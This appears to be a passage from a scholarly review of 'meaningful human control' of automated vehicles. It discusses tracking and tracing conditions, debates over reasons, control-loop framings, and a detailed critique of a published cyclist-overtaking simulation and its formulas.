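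The law's authority over John is similar. It comes from a legislature that citizens can vote out, and a law passed yesterday binds him as much as an old one. Mecacci and colleagues rely on this kind of legitimacy when they discuss cars that imitate how humans drive, including speeding. Designers who built such cars would in effect be legalising speeding, which they have no democratic authority to do, even though their reasons are more distal than the driver's.

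Mecacci and colleagues use a zebra crossing as their main example. They arrange four groups in a pyramid, with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users at the bottom, followed by drivers and passengers, vehicle designers, and the road authority at the top. The system responds to the lowest group whose reasons are compatible with those of the groups above. When a pedestrian crosses lawfully, the car stops, and a driver who tries to keep going loses control of it. When a pedestrian stands in the road to hold up traffic, priority passes to the people in the car. They may honk or steer carefully around the pedestrian, but the road authority's rules still protect the pedestrian from being run over.

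These results are sensible, but proximity cannot explain why pedestrians come before drivers, since both are about equally close to the car's behaviour. Mecacci and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the ranking "just a normative decision" made because pedestrians are more vulnerable and lose more when they lack control. They also describe the algorithm as neutral between values, arguing that it determines whose values the system follows and leaves the content of those values to the people who hold them. This is hard to accept, because putting pedestrians before drivers is itself a choice of values, even if a reasonable one.

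Mecacci and Santoni de Sio leave the choice of which reasons count as a normative question on which reasonable people and policymakers may disagree. Santoni de Sio and colleagues go further, arguing that society has to identify the relevant people and reasons through a process that should not be standardised once and for all. On this view, the scale only orders the candidate reasons, and choosing among them is an ethical and political matter.

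That is a good defence of the scale as a map of reasons. The scale can remind an engineer that a car may respond correctly to every pedal input and still not follow the driver's plan, or that nobody has consulted the pedestrians. It is a weaker defence of the algorithm, which turns positions on the scale into priorities. If people also have to choose those priorities politically, the algorithm only carries out a decision already made.

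### Reasons that belong to everyone

Veluwenkamp's objection begins with a distinction between two kinds of reason. A *motivating* reason is what moves someone to act. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting, whether or not the person knows it. Someone who wrongly believes that it will rain has a motivating reason to take an umbrella, but no normative one. The intentions and plans on the proximity scale are states of mind, so they belong with motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that meaningful human control requires normative reasons, because the theories of responsibility it is based on require them. A drug addict, for example, acts on motivating reasons all the time but lacks the ability to respond to the good reasons for stopping.

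Veluwenkamp points out, as do Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, that the distinction between motivating and normative reasons is separate from the scale from proximal to distal. Lucy's intention to keep straight on is a proximal motivating reason, and John's plan to go home is a distal one. The wreck in the fog gives Lucy a normative reason to swerve that she does not know about. Veluwenkamp would keep the scale but place only normative reasons on it.

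Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, doubts that tracking only normative reasons always works. A car that did so would rightly refuse to drive over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge, but it might also refuse to take a gambling addict to the casino with their child's college fund. Kozlovski thinks the second refusal seems wrong, however bad the addict's decision, and suggests that designers could exclude the choice of destination from the reasons a car considers. Veluwenkamp could perhaps reply that people's right to make their own mistakes is itself a normative reason, though engineers would then have to determine how far that right extends.

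The second part of Veluwenkamp's paper turns on who a reason belongs to. If I should visit my mother because she is *my* mother, the reason is agent-relative: it applies to me and not to a stranger. If I should visit her because the visit would create happiness, the reason is agent-neutral, and visiting anyone else would be just as good if it created as much happiness. Classical utilitarianism holds that all moral reasons are of this second kind. The argument then runs as follows:

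1. A theory of meaningful human control should identify who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. Tracking plays an important part in identifying them.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot play that part.
4. So the theory is incompatible with any ethics on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

The third premise is the most important. On a utilitarian view, the operator and the designer share the reason for avoiding a pedestrian, so when a car responds to that reason, we cannot tell from its behaviour whose reason it is tracking. The second premise rests on what supporters of the theory have written. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, for example, say that identifying who holds which reasons helps to determine who is in control, and to what extent. The first premise is more open to dispute, because Santoni de Sio and colleagues decline to specify how much control makes someone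 responsible.

Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Supporters could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but they would then have to reject a large family of ethical theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but would then lose the support of the theories of responsibility they started from. Or they could stop using tracking to assign responsibility and rely on tracing alone. Veluwenkamp prefers this last option.

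Baum and colleagues offer another reply. In their example, which concerns AI agents that do office work, a research leader's AI secretary must keep unpublished manuscripts confidential. Perhaps everyone has some reason to respect confidentiality, but the leader's position in the institution binds her to it in a particular way. Roles therefore attach reasons to people, even if the reasons were neutral to begin with. In the same way, a braking fault gives a carmaker's safety engineer a reason to act that a passer-by does not have. Baum and colleagues accept that this limits the theory to cases where somebody has such a role.

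This helps in practice because carmakers and road authorities have defined roles. But the role, rather than tracking, identifies the responsible person, since a car that brakes for pedestrians would behave the same way whether it was tracking the engineer's reason or the regulator's. Veluwenkamp's preferred option therefore looks right for shared reasons like this one, though tracking can still identify people when the reason is plainly one person's own, such as Lucy's plan to go home.

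### When the reasons do not settle the choice

Even if everyone agreed on which reasons count, those reasons might not determine what to do. Kozlovski calls this *reasons underdetermination*. The central example, taken from Raz, is a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career is better, and they are not exactly equal. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would decide the matter, but for most people it would not. Raz thought people face choices like this most of the time.

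Kozlovski argues that the proximity scale cannot accommodate such cases. Giving each reason a "proximity value" lets a system compare any two reasons numerically, as though they shared a unit, but many values have no common unit. Kozlovski imagines an army officer deciding how to respond to a mutiny by unpaid soldiers, and finds it absurd to suppose that a calculation could produce the one best answer.

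This reading is not quite fair to the 2019 paper. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say there that proximity is not an absolute value and that only relative position matters, so the scale needs an order but not a unit. The 2023 paper does call proximity a unit of measurement, which makes Kozlovski's reading easier to understand. The objection still applies in a different form, because an order can contain ties. Suppose two people share a driverless taxi. One has a train to catch, and the other gets carsick when the car takes bends quickly. Both reasons concern the whole trip and are about equally distant from the car's behaviour. The algorithm gives no way to choose between them, and it is far from obvious that either matters more.

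Kozlovski describes some possible solutions without endorsing any. Designers could adopt one precise reading of a vague standard, such as a fixed limit on sideways acceleration in bends. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that people can create a new reason for an option by committing themselves to it, but it is unclear who would make that commitment on behalf of a taxi. Others would have the system make no recommendation in such cases. That may suit software that advises a doctor, but a moving car has to take the bend at some speed.

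The lack of a best answer may do little harm in the taxi case, since either speed is defensible. But if the carsick passenger later asks why the car drove as it did, the car's maker could truthfully cite the other passenger's train and still not explain why the train mattered more. Kozlovski concludes that giving people access to a system's reasons is far from enough to satisfy the tracing condition.

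Other researchers have moved away from ranking reasons by distance. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) gives weights to different people's reasons, which avoids ties but requires somebody to choose the numbers. Baum and colleagues instead follow the philosopher John Horty in treating reasons as defaults, which hold unless something defeats them. "Do not cross a solid line" would be a default, and a child in the road with an empty lane alongside would defeat it. The exception depends on the facts of the case, so nobody has to decide whether traffic rules are more distal than the wish to swerve. Defaults need only a partial order, in which some pairs of reasons have no ranking, so they do not settle the dispute in the taxi. But designers could at least see that nobody had yet decided between the train and the carsickness.

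## Where tracking and tracing sit in the loops

Weights, rankings and defaults help designers choose between reasons, but they don't specify how a chosen reason affects steering and braking, or how the people responsible for the car relate to its control loops. In *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, Calvert and Mecacci (2020) try to connect both conditions of meaningful human control to a vehicle's control system. In one of their diagrams, an automated vehicle tracks its human users' intentions, and an observer can trace the chain of control from the vehicle back to the users.

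The controller depends on the degree of automation. In a fully automated vehicle it is the automated driving system, and in a partly automated one it is that system and the driver together. The tracking and tracing conditions apply to the whole arrangement. A qualified driver at the wheel can therefore bring a car under meaningful human control, but only because the car and driver together meet both conditions.

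### What each condition consists of

Calvert and Mecacci break each condition down in a chart. The tracking chart lists the people and groups whose reasons could influence the vehicle, from the driver to society as a whole, and then orders their reasons on the proximity scale. The right response to a reason can differ between legal systems. One country might give more freedom to a driver rushing to the emergency room than to one rushing to work, and another might not.

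The tracing chart has two main branches, "knowledge and capacity" and "moral awareness". Knowledge comes from experience and training, which can be formal (driving lessons) or informal (reading the car's manual). Capacity is the ability to perform driving tasks, from general planning to movements a driver makes without thinking. Moral awareness means the person knows generally accepted values, understands their own role, and accepts moral and legal responsibility for what the system does.

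Michon's levels classify what a person wants under tracking and what a person can do under tracing. For example, a driver may have a good tactical reason to overtake before the exit but lack the tactical skill to do it safely. Capacity is an addition to the 2018 definition of tracing, which mentioned only understanding, although the same paper also called for people who are able to carry out their tasks.

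The charts work well as a checklist, but an assessor could tick "knowledge" for the engineers and "moral awareness" for the driver and miss that the original condition requires both in one person. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, calls the charts a "solid and comprehensive foundation" for later work. The 2020 paper made more modest claims, describing a generic taxonomy as unrealistic, and it stopped subdividing the charts where further detail would have relied on unproven theories.

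### Which way the arrows point

In *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (2023 preprint, 2024 book chapter), Calvert, Johnsen and George redrew the tracking and tracing conditions as arrows in a framework that covers people, vehicles and infrastructure. Each has a row for reasons and a row for the components that exercise control, such as drivers, driving software and traffic signals. The tracking arrows represent those components following human reasons, and the tracing arrow represents "humans tracing system ability".

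Tracing therefore led from the car to a responsible person in 2020, but from a person to what the car can do in 2023. The 2020 direction is still in use. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a driving-simulator study, states the tracing condition as the possibility of tracing responsibility for a system's behaviour to at least one human.

Both directions make sense, since an investigator works backwards after a crash, but someone must have the relevant understanding beforehand. But the 2023 arrow is closer to the original definition, and a requirement that only works backwards is too easy to satisfy. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe carmakers who know the limits of their systems and of human drivers, and who shift all responsibility to the drivers by having them accept terms and conditions. An investigator can then trace responsibility to a named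 driver, even though that driver may badly overestimate the car.

A third reading appears in *Automated Vehicles*, where Calvert, Johnsen and George simplify the 2023 work and describe the tracing lines as people monitoring the automated mobility system. This is awkward in a loop model because monitoring is already part of the loop, where it supplies the measurement. A control-centre operator watching a screen, for example, is part of the feedback. Tracing should instead cover whether the operator understands what an alarm means and accepts that responding to it is their job.

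### From a reason to the car's behaviour

Suppose a road authority lowers the limit on a motorway from 100 to 70 km/h to protect people working beside the traffic. This reason must change the car's reference, which is its target speed, and the car must then reach that speed. The tracking condition covers the whole path from the reason to the car's behaviour, while reference tracking in control engineering covers only the second step.

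Now suppose that the car takes its target from an out-of-date map, which still gives 100 km/h, and travels at 101. The gap between what the car does and what the reason calls for has two parts:

actual speed − required speed = (actual speed − reference) + (reference − required speed)

101 − 70 = (101 − 100) + (100 − 70)

31 = 1 + 30

An engineer who tests only the speed loop finds an error of 1 km/h and sees no problem. But the car passes the workers 31 km/h too fast, because it is following a badly chosen reference speed.

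This sum is not a general measure of tracking, because few reasons call for an exact number. A total of zero also does not prove that the car tracks anything. For example, a lane-keeping camera could freeze on an image taken when the car was in the middle of its lane. On a straight road with no wind, the car would stay in the middle, and both the measured and the real error would be zero. If the road then curved with a radius of 1,000 metres, the car would continue straight at 108 km/h, cross the 0.85 metres between its side and the lane marking, and leave the lane after about 1.4 seconds.

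Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use a similar case, adapted from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, to explain what Robert Nozick meant by tracking the truth. Someone watching a Wimbledon final goes to make coffee when Federer is about to beat Nadal. On returning, the viewer sees Federer serve at match point, switches off and concludes that Federer is this year's champion. But rain has stopped play, and the BBC is showing the previous year's final, in which Federer beat Nadal. Federer does go on to win this year's match. The viewer's belief is true and well supported, but it would have been the same if Federer had lost. Likewise, the frozen camera would show a centred car even if the car were not centred, and it is right only while the road happens to be straight.

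Nozick's remedy was to look at what would happen if things were different. Applied to a car, it gives two tests:

- If the reason no longer applied, would the car stop acting on it?
- If the reason applied in other circumstances, would the car still act on it?

The frozen camera fails the second test as soon as the road bends. A car that always drove at 70 km/h would drive past the workers at the right speed but fail the first test, because it would still be doing 70 after they had left. A record of small errors can replace these tests only if it happens to include the changes that matter.

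Tracking does not require a small error either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a cockpit fuel gauge that always shows 10 per cent too much, so that 50 litres appear as 55. The gauge tracks the fuel for a crew who know about the bias, but not for a new crew who haven't been told. Tracking can therefore depend on the kind of knowledge that belongs under tracing, so the two conditions are less separate than a pair of arrows suggests.

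Because reasons enter the hierarchy at different levels, tracking can hold at one level and fail at another. Baum and colleagues point out that a system can track proximal reasons perfectly and still fail to track distal ones. The 2016 Tesla crash fits this description. The driver had not touched the controls for a long time, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that a better system would have responded to his inactivity by slowing down gradually and stopping in the emergency lane. This would have served his plan to arrive safely, even though he had formed no intention to brake. The reverse can also happen, as when a driverless taxi takes a passenger to the right address by the requested route but ignores every request to brake more gently.

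*CARE Drive* (2026), a framework for testing how AI models that process images and text respond to reasons in driving, accordingly treats tracking as spanning moral, strategic, tactical and operational levels. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, adds that tracking must run through every component of the car's decision-making, from perception and prediction to evaluation and control. The frozen camera breaks the path at perception, and the old map breaks it where the car gets its target. The claim that a car meets the tracking condition is therefore incomplete without whose reason it tracks and at what level.

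### The people around the loop

Tracing has no comparable path through the loop. In the cruise control described earlier, the speed error changes many times a second, while the gain stays the same until somebody retunes the controller. A driver's understanding of the car is more like the gain, because it affects how the driver responds to signals but is not itself a signal. When Calvert and Mecacci simulate a car that repeatedly overtakes a cyclist, they leave tracing out of the quantity the car maximises during each encounter and update tracing only between encounters.

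Much of what matters for tracing happens before the loop starts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. Pilots should normally defer to it in a split-second emergency, but may overrule it in some cases, for example when the other aircraft's pilot has obviously overruled that aircraft's system. Pilots therefore have a duty to check in advance that the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do. If a pilot neglects this check and the system later prevents them from avoiding a collision, they may be responsible for the earlier neglect. But no pilot can inspect everything, so designers have a duty to make such checks feasible, and responsibility may lie with them if they have failed to do so.

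The same division of duties makes sense for cars. A driver should find out whether the lane-keeping works in fog before driving into it, and the carmaker should make that easy. Training and experience can both improve the driver's judgment. Calvert and colleagues give the example of a driver who nearly hits a braking car and afterwards keeps a longer distance. Design can help by making the system's limits easier to see or by giving the driver a task that people can perform.

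An objection is that some of this changes quickly. Drivers can fall asleep, and pressing one button can put the car into a mode they do not understand. In interviews with Tesla users, Suryana found that the driving mode was one factor in how clearly anyone could assign responsibility. But pressing the button changes only what the driver needs to understand, not how much they understand. Sleep is harder to account for, because it removes the driver's capacity, which Calvert and Mecacci count under tracing.

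It is probably best to divide capacity into skill, which is lasting and belongs to tracing, and alertness, which varies during the trip and belongs to the loop, as does the state of the sensors. A sleeping driver leaves the loop open. Responsibility for the result may still trace back to the driver's decision to set off tired, as it does for a drunk driver, or to a designer who relied on people to stay alert for hours with nothing to do.

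### Setting a target or blocking an action

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, summarizing Michon, write that higher levels of driving "coordinate and constrain lower ones". An outer loop coordinates an inner one by setting its target, whereas the two-rule algorithm for conflicting reasons only constrains, by letting distal reasons block nearer ones.

Whether a following distance is a target or a minimum matters when a car has to move between two lorries to reach an exit. Suppose the car should keep 30 metres from the lorry in front, but moving over would leave only 25. If 30 metres is a target, the shortfall is an error of 5 metres, and the car can move over and then drop back a little. If 30 metres is a minimum enforced by a veto, the car is not allowed to move over and misses the exit. The target seems more sensible here, but if moving over would leave only 8 metres, the same loop would register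 an error of 22 metres and, without another rule, could still move the car over and then start correcting.

Target-setting thus lets a bad target pass straight down the hierarchy. The inner loops follow it, as they did in the car with the old map, and a better inner loop only makes the car follow the mistake more exactly. The outer loop can also stop sending targets, in which case the inner loop keeps working towards the last one. To catch either failure, information has to travel upwards, or something outside the chain has to check the target.

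A veto can also fail by ruling out every useful action. In an example from Calvert and colleagues' white paper, double-parked cars block an automated vehicle, which could get past only by crossing a solid line, and its safety settings do not allow that. The two-rule algorithm, working exactly as written, would also keep the car where it is, because nobody's life is at stake, so nothing overrides the traffic rule. In the white paper, a traffic management centre solves the problem by giving the car permission to cross the line on this occasion.

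A veto also depends on someone or something detecting the conflict. If a car's software does not detect that a driver's inattention conflicts with the plan to arrive safely, no veto occurs and the car drives on. If the software wrongly detects a conflict, the resulting veto can stop the car unnecessarily.

Practical designs can combine targets with limits. Calvert and colleagues locate human reasons both in what the vehicle's control system optimises and in the constraints on it. A veto works as a safeguard only if its information is independent of the target's. For the car with the old map, a veto based on the temporary signs would have slowed the car, but one that took its speed limits from the same map would have been useless. *A Human Reasons-based Supervision Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* offers another option.

 

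This supervision framework detects when the car's behaviour differs from what people would expect, and prompts the car to replan. It doesn't set the new target or block the old one. In the double-parking case, it would help only if the planner's options included crossing the line.

Vetoes also make tracking harder to test. If the speed limit falls from 100 to 80 km/h, a car that uses the limit as its target slows to 80, but a car doing 60 for some other reason correctly stays at 60. Unchanged behaviour is a failure only when the changed reason requires different behaviour, so a tester would have to repeat the trial with the car doing 95.

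### A partly automated car, level by level

The table applies the tracking and tracing conditions to a level 2 car on a motorway. The system steers within the lane and adjusts the speed to the traffic, while the driver chooses the lanes and watches the road. Software can set a reference or measure a result, but only people can satisfy the tracing condition. A condition may also be met at one level of control but not at another. For example, an engineer who knows when the lane-keeping fails may accept responsibility for the steering, while nobody properly understands whether to use it in fog.

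| Level | Who or what sets the reference | Who or what measures the result | Tracking question | Tracing question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | The driver chooses the destination; the navigation system may propose the route | The driver and the navigation system compare position and expected arrival time with the plan | If the driver's plan changed, would the trip change with it? | Does the driver know which parts of the route lie outside the operational design domain, and accept responsibility for using the system there? |
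| Tactical | The driver chooses the lane, maximum speed and following distance; the software lowers the speed behind slower traffic | The driver watches the road; sensors measure the distance to the car ahead | If workers appeared beside the road, would the car slow down, through either the software or the driver? | Does the driver know which hazards the software can miss, have the skill to deal with them, and accept that watching for them is the driver's job? |
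| Operational | The software calculates a path and a target speed; the driver can override both | Cameras and other sensors measure lane position and speed; the driver notices drifting or harsh braking | If the lane curved, or the driver turned the wheel to avoid something, would the car follow? | Does at least one person, such as an engineer or the driver, understand when the steering and braking can fail and accept that others may hold them to account for it? |

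## A numerical model of a car overtaking a cyclist

Calvert and Mecacci simulate a car that repeatedly overtakes a cyclist, using a model small enough to check by hand. To do this, they had to quantify both conditions of meaningful human control. Their formulas combine the gap to the cyclist, the car's speed, the time it has waited and its record so far into one score for control. The car uses most of the same quantities to decide when to overtake. Calvert and Mecacci present the case as a demonstration and call their parameter values "arbitrary, but nevertheless logical".

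### The street and the cyclist

A level 4 car on an urban street with traffic in both directions comes up behind a cyclist. The cyclist rides at a steady 4 metres per second (14 km/h), and the car's desired speed is 12 metres per second (43 km/h). The car has up to one minute (600 steps of 0.1 seconds) to overtake. The simulation runs 200 of these encounters in a row so that the car can learn from each one.

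The model treats the car and the cyclist as points. To allow for their widths, Calvert and Mecacci subtract both from the width of the lane, which leaves 1.2 metres of free space between the kerb and the centre line. The cyclist normally rides 0.5 metres from the kerb but sways from side to side:

sideways movement (m) = 0.6 × sin(−t ÷ 5) + 0.2 × M

Here t is time and M is a random number between 0 and 1. The car has the cyclist's position at each moment but cannot predict the next swing.

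### From reasons to a control score

At the top of the model is a sum:

control = tracking + tracing

Tracking is also a sum, of two reasons that people have:

tracking = R_safe + R_dur

R_safe is a tactical reason, the general moral intention not to cause an accident or make anyone feel unsafe. R_dur is a strategic reason, the driver's wish for a short trip. Each number measures how well the car satisfies the reason, not how strongly anyone holds it. Calvert and Mecacci assume that the car steers and brakes as it should, so they leave out operational reasons.

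The safety score depends on two gaps and the speed:

safety = [log(a₁ × w_cyc ÷ v) + log(a₂ × w_line ÷ v)] ÷ b

Here w_cyc is the gap between the car and the cyclist, w_line is the gap between the car and the centre line, and v is the car's speed. R_safe equals this value, with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. Calvert and Mecacci chose a logarithm because danger is severe very close to an object and falls quickly with distance.

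The duration score depends on the time T that the car takes to pass the cyclist, and on how far its speed is from the desired speed v₀:

R_dur = c₁ ÷ T^(1/c) + (1 − c₁) × (v₀ − |v − v₀|) ÷ v₀

The root has degree c = 3, so the first part of the score is inversely proportional to the cube root of the time T, measured in seconds. At the desired speed, the score is 1 after 1 second, 0.6 after 8 seconds and 0.47 after 27 seconds.

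Tracing is a product:

tracing = knowledge × capacity

knowledge = d₁ + (1 − d₁) × (1 − 1 ÷ k^h)

capacity = d₂ + (1 − d₂) × min(1 − q × bad encounters ÷ k, 1)

The number of encounters so far is k. A bad encounter is one in which the cyclist moves into the car's path while being overtaken. Calvert and Mecacci multiply capacity by knowledge because they consider each irrelevant without the other. For example, someone who knows how to drive but cannot move or give instructions cannot use that knowledge.

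| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₂ | Sensitivity to the two gaps | 1 |
| b | Scale of the safety score | 5 |
| c | Sensitivity to passing time | 3 |
| c₁ | Share of the duration score that depends on time, not speed | 0.8 |
| d₁ | Base level of knowledge | 0.4 |
| h | Sensitivity to experience | Not given |
| d₂ | Base level of capacity | 0.5 |
| q | Weight of bad encounters | 2 |

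Suppose that 2 of the first 20 encounters went badly. Capacity is then

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 2 × 2 ÷ 20) = 0.9

If h is 1, knowledge is 0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − 1 ÷ 20) = 0.97, and tracing is 0.97 × 0.9 = 0.87. If the car scores 0.7 for safety and 0.6 for duration at some moment, its control score is 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.87 = 2.17, out of a possible 3.

### When the car overtakes

In every step, the car looks for the gap and speed that give the highest tracking score. It adds 1 centimetre to the gap for every bad encounter so far. It starts to overtake as soon as

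2 × knowledge × capacity × R_safe − R_dur > 0

Calvert and Mecacci explain that the factor of 2 balances the two sides and has no physical meaning. Dividing R_dur by 2 × knowledge × capacity gives the safety score the car needs before it will overtake. The table gives this score for a car with no bad encounters on its first attempt and for the car with 2 bad encounters in 20.

| Time waited | Safety score needed, first encounter | Safety score needed, after 20 encounters |
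|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.25 (impossible) | 0.57 |
| 8 seconds | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| 27 seconds | 0.58 | 0.27 |

The longer the car waits, the less safety it requires, because of a minus sign in the model. Calvert and Mecacci intend this because they want a falling duration score to trigger the manoeuvre. Human drivers also grow impatient behind a cyclist, but whether an automated car should require less safety the longer it waits is a choice of values.

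Experience has a similar effect. After 20 encounters, the car accepts a safety score less than half of what it needed at first, even though one encounter in ten went badly. The car in the model never reacts to the cyclist once it has started to overtake, so experience does not make it any better at reacting. Its lower requirement is therefore hard to defend by saying that a practised driver can safely use a smaller gap than a beginner.

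### The reported results

Calvert and Mecacci report that as the car gained experience, bad encounters became rarer, the control score rose and the car overtook sooner. They attribute the higher score to improvements in safety, duration and tracing together. They write in their discussion that travel time increased, but this is probably a slip, since their results and the decision rule both suggest that it decreased. The car's speed stayed at the desired 12 metres per second throughout.

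Within one encounter, the duration score drops quickly while the car waits, and the safety score rises and falls as the cyclist sways. The car starts to overtake when the safety score is high enough given the current duration score.

Calvert and Mecacci did not compare their car's controller with any other, saying that a comparison would not be valid for this kind of demonstration. The results therefore can't show whether formulas based on human reasons work better than an ordinary program that learns to leave cyclists more room.

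### The model as loops

Calvert and Mecacci describe their model as a control approach, and its parts run at different speeds.

| Part | What it measures | What it changes | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast loop | Gaps, speed, time waited | Chosen gap and speed, decision to overtake | Every 0.1 seconds |
| Overtaking | Nothing | Nothing | Once begun, until the car has passed |
| Slow loop | Whether the cyclist moved into the car's path | Capacity, extra gap | After each encounter |
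| Counter | Number of encounters | Knowledge | After each encounter |

The fast loop searches for the gap and speed with the highest score instead of following a fixed reference. That gap and speed then serve as references for steering and braking, which the model assumes to be perfect.

The slow loop corrects itself because a bad encounter lowers capacity, which raises the safety score the car needs next time. If the first encounter goes badly, capacity falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 2) = 0, which is below its supposed base level of 0.5. The car then cannot overtake in the second encounter, however wide the gap. It spends a minute behind the cyclist, which does not count as a bad encounter, so its record improves to one bad encounter in two and capacity returns to 0.5.

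Knowledge has no such feedback. It rises with each encounter, good or bad, so it is a counter and not a loop.

The overtaking itself is open loop. The car must gain 12 metres on the cyclist: 5 metres of following distance, 5 metres for its own length and 2 metres of buffer. At a speed difference of 8 metres per second, this takes 1.5 seconds. If t in the swaying formula counts steps of 0.1 seconds, the cyclist takes almost as long, 1.57 seconds, to swing from one extreme to the other.

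This makes it risky to start overtaking when the gap is widest. Suppose the cyclist is as close to the kerb as possible and the car sets off with a gap of 0.6 metres. Without the random part of the movement, the cyclist moves 0.6 metres towards the car in the next 0.8 seconds. The front of the car draws level with the cyclist after 0.6 seconds and the rear after 1.25 seconds, so the car and cyclist collide. A car that measured the gap again after half a second could still brake or move over. If t counts seconds instead, the cyclist sways ten times more slowly, and the open loop does much less harm.

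Markkula and colleagues found that truck drivers in a simulated near-crash also steered open loop, but those drivers had little time to do anything else. The car in Calvert and Mecacci's model gives up feedback in a routine manoeuvre and learns from a collision only afterwards. That is acceptable in a simulation but not on a street, and Calvert and Mecacci note that a real car would need some way to avoid the resulting collisions.

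### Checking the safety formula

The published safety formula does not work with the published values. Suppose that the car is midway between the cyclist and the centre line, with 0.6 metres on each side, and travelling at 12 metres per second. Then

safety = [log(0.6 ÷ 12) + log(0.6 ÷ 12)] ÷ 5 = (−3.0 − 3.0) ÷ 5 = −1.2

R_safe is therefore 0. The score is positive only if the product of the two gaps exceeds the square of the speed. With about 1.2 metres in total for the two gaps, the car's speed would have to be below 0.6 metres per second, too slow to catch a cyclist travelling at 4 metres per second. At 12 metres per second, each gap would have to be more than 12 metres wide. The result is the same whether b divides both logarithms or only the second.

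If R_safe is 0, the decision rule becomes −R_dur > 0. R_dur is positive at any speed the car might use, so the car would never overtake. But it does overtake in the reported simulation, so the program must have used a different formula or different values.

Calvert and Mecacci describe safety as a function of the car's "inverted speed", so v in the formula may already stand for 1 divided by the speed. Dividing by v would then mean multiplying by the speed. The program may instead have scaled the gaps, for example by using centimetres. The table gives R_safe for two gaps of 0.6 metres under each assumption.

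| Speed | As published | With v as inverted speed | With gaps in centimetres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 0 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 12 m/s | 0 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| 20 m/s | 0 | 0.99 | 0.44 |

Inverting the speed gives plausible values at 12 metres per second but wrongly scores faster driving as safer, even though a car that passes close and fast can knock a cyclist off balance. The inversion also fits the results poorly. Going from 12 to 20 metres per second would raise the safety score by 0.20 and lower the speed part of the duration score by only 0.13, so a car maximising tracking would speed up. The reported speed did not change, though a speed limit in the program may explain this.

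If distances are measured in centimetres, the safety score falls with speed, as it should. But this correction is a guess, and the paper gives its distances in metres. The paper has at least one other misprint, since it assigns two different values to the symbol for the size of the cyclist's swing. The error in the safety score may well be only in the printed text, but anyone reproducing the results has to guess how to correct it.

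Even with the right scale, the formula would still give the cyclist and the centre line equal weight if b divides both logarithms. A car that passes 0.2 metres from the cyclist and 1 metre from the line would get the same safety score as one with those distances swapped. Changing a₁ or a₂ would not help, because a multiplier inside a logarithm only adds a constant to the score. Giving the cyclist more weight than the line would require a separate coefficient in front of each logarithm.

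### Why adding the two conditions is a mistake

Suppose one car satisfies people's reasons very well, with a tracking score of 1.7, but nobody understands it or accepts responsibility for it, so its tracing score is 0. A second car scores 0.8 on both tracking and tracing. The first car has the higher total, 1.7 compared with 1.6.

The theory behind the model implies the opposite result because it requires both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that a system without tracing is not under meaningful human control, "no matter how intelligent and reason-responsive" it may be. Multiplying the scores would meet this requirement, giving the first car 0 and the second 0.64.

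Calvert and Mecacci acknowledge that the choice between adding and multiplying was arbitrary and say there is no evidence either way. But they multiply knowledge and capacity because each is irrelevant without the other, and that reason applies just as well to tracking and tracing, which they add. The decision rule does multiply tracing by the safety score, so a car with no tracing can't overtake. When the model scores the result, however, tracking can make up for missing tracing.

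Tracking can contribute about twice as much to the total as tracing, although the paper says the two conditions have equal weight. This is because tracking is the sum of two scores that normally go up to 1, whereas tracing is the product of two such scores.

The same problem occurs within tracking. A car that overtakes at once, scoring 0.2 for safety and 1 for duration, gets a total of 1.2. A car that waits, scoring 0.8 for safety and 0.4 for duration, gets the same total. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) avoids this in a later overtaking controller by setting a separate minimum for each person's reasons.

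The Delft team had already used a stricter method for tracing. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe this "evaluation cascade", published in 2019, which scores four aspects from 0 to 5: operational control, human involvement, understanding of the system and awareness of moral responsibility. At each stage the result is the lowest score so far. A car that people could drive either manually or automatically scored 5, 4, 2 and 2, so its final score was 2. The average, 3.25, would have hidden the weak understanding. But the cascade takes the best score for each aspect from anyone involved, so it can combine one person's understanding with another's sense of responsibility, as the 2020 tracing chart can.

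### Whose knowledge, and whose reasons?

In the model, knowledge grows with the number of times the car has met the cyclist, regardless of what any person understands. If h is 1, knowledge rises from 0.4 to 0.7 by the second encounter and to almost 1 by the two-hundredth, even if no engineer looks at the data and every encounter ends in a collision. Part of the reported rise in the control score is therefore built into the formula.

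The formula leaves out the other half of tracing, awareness of one's own responsibility, because Calvert and Mecacci assume that the driver or the designers have it. This keeps the model simple, but the simulation cannot detect the responsibility gap that the theory was meant to prevent. Its results would not change if the designers and the passenger each believed the other was responsible.

Capacity is easier to defend, since a responsible person should know the record of failures. An engineer who read that 2 of 20 encounters had gone badly might find out why and stop the car from overtaking swaying cyclists. But the record adds to human understanding only if somebody reads it. In simulator experiments described in his dissertation, Suryana found that behavioural data could capture some aspects of tracking, but that tracing could not be inferred from behaviour alone. The model could be improved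 by raising knowledge only when a person has reviewed the encounters.

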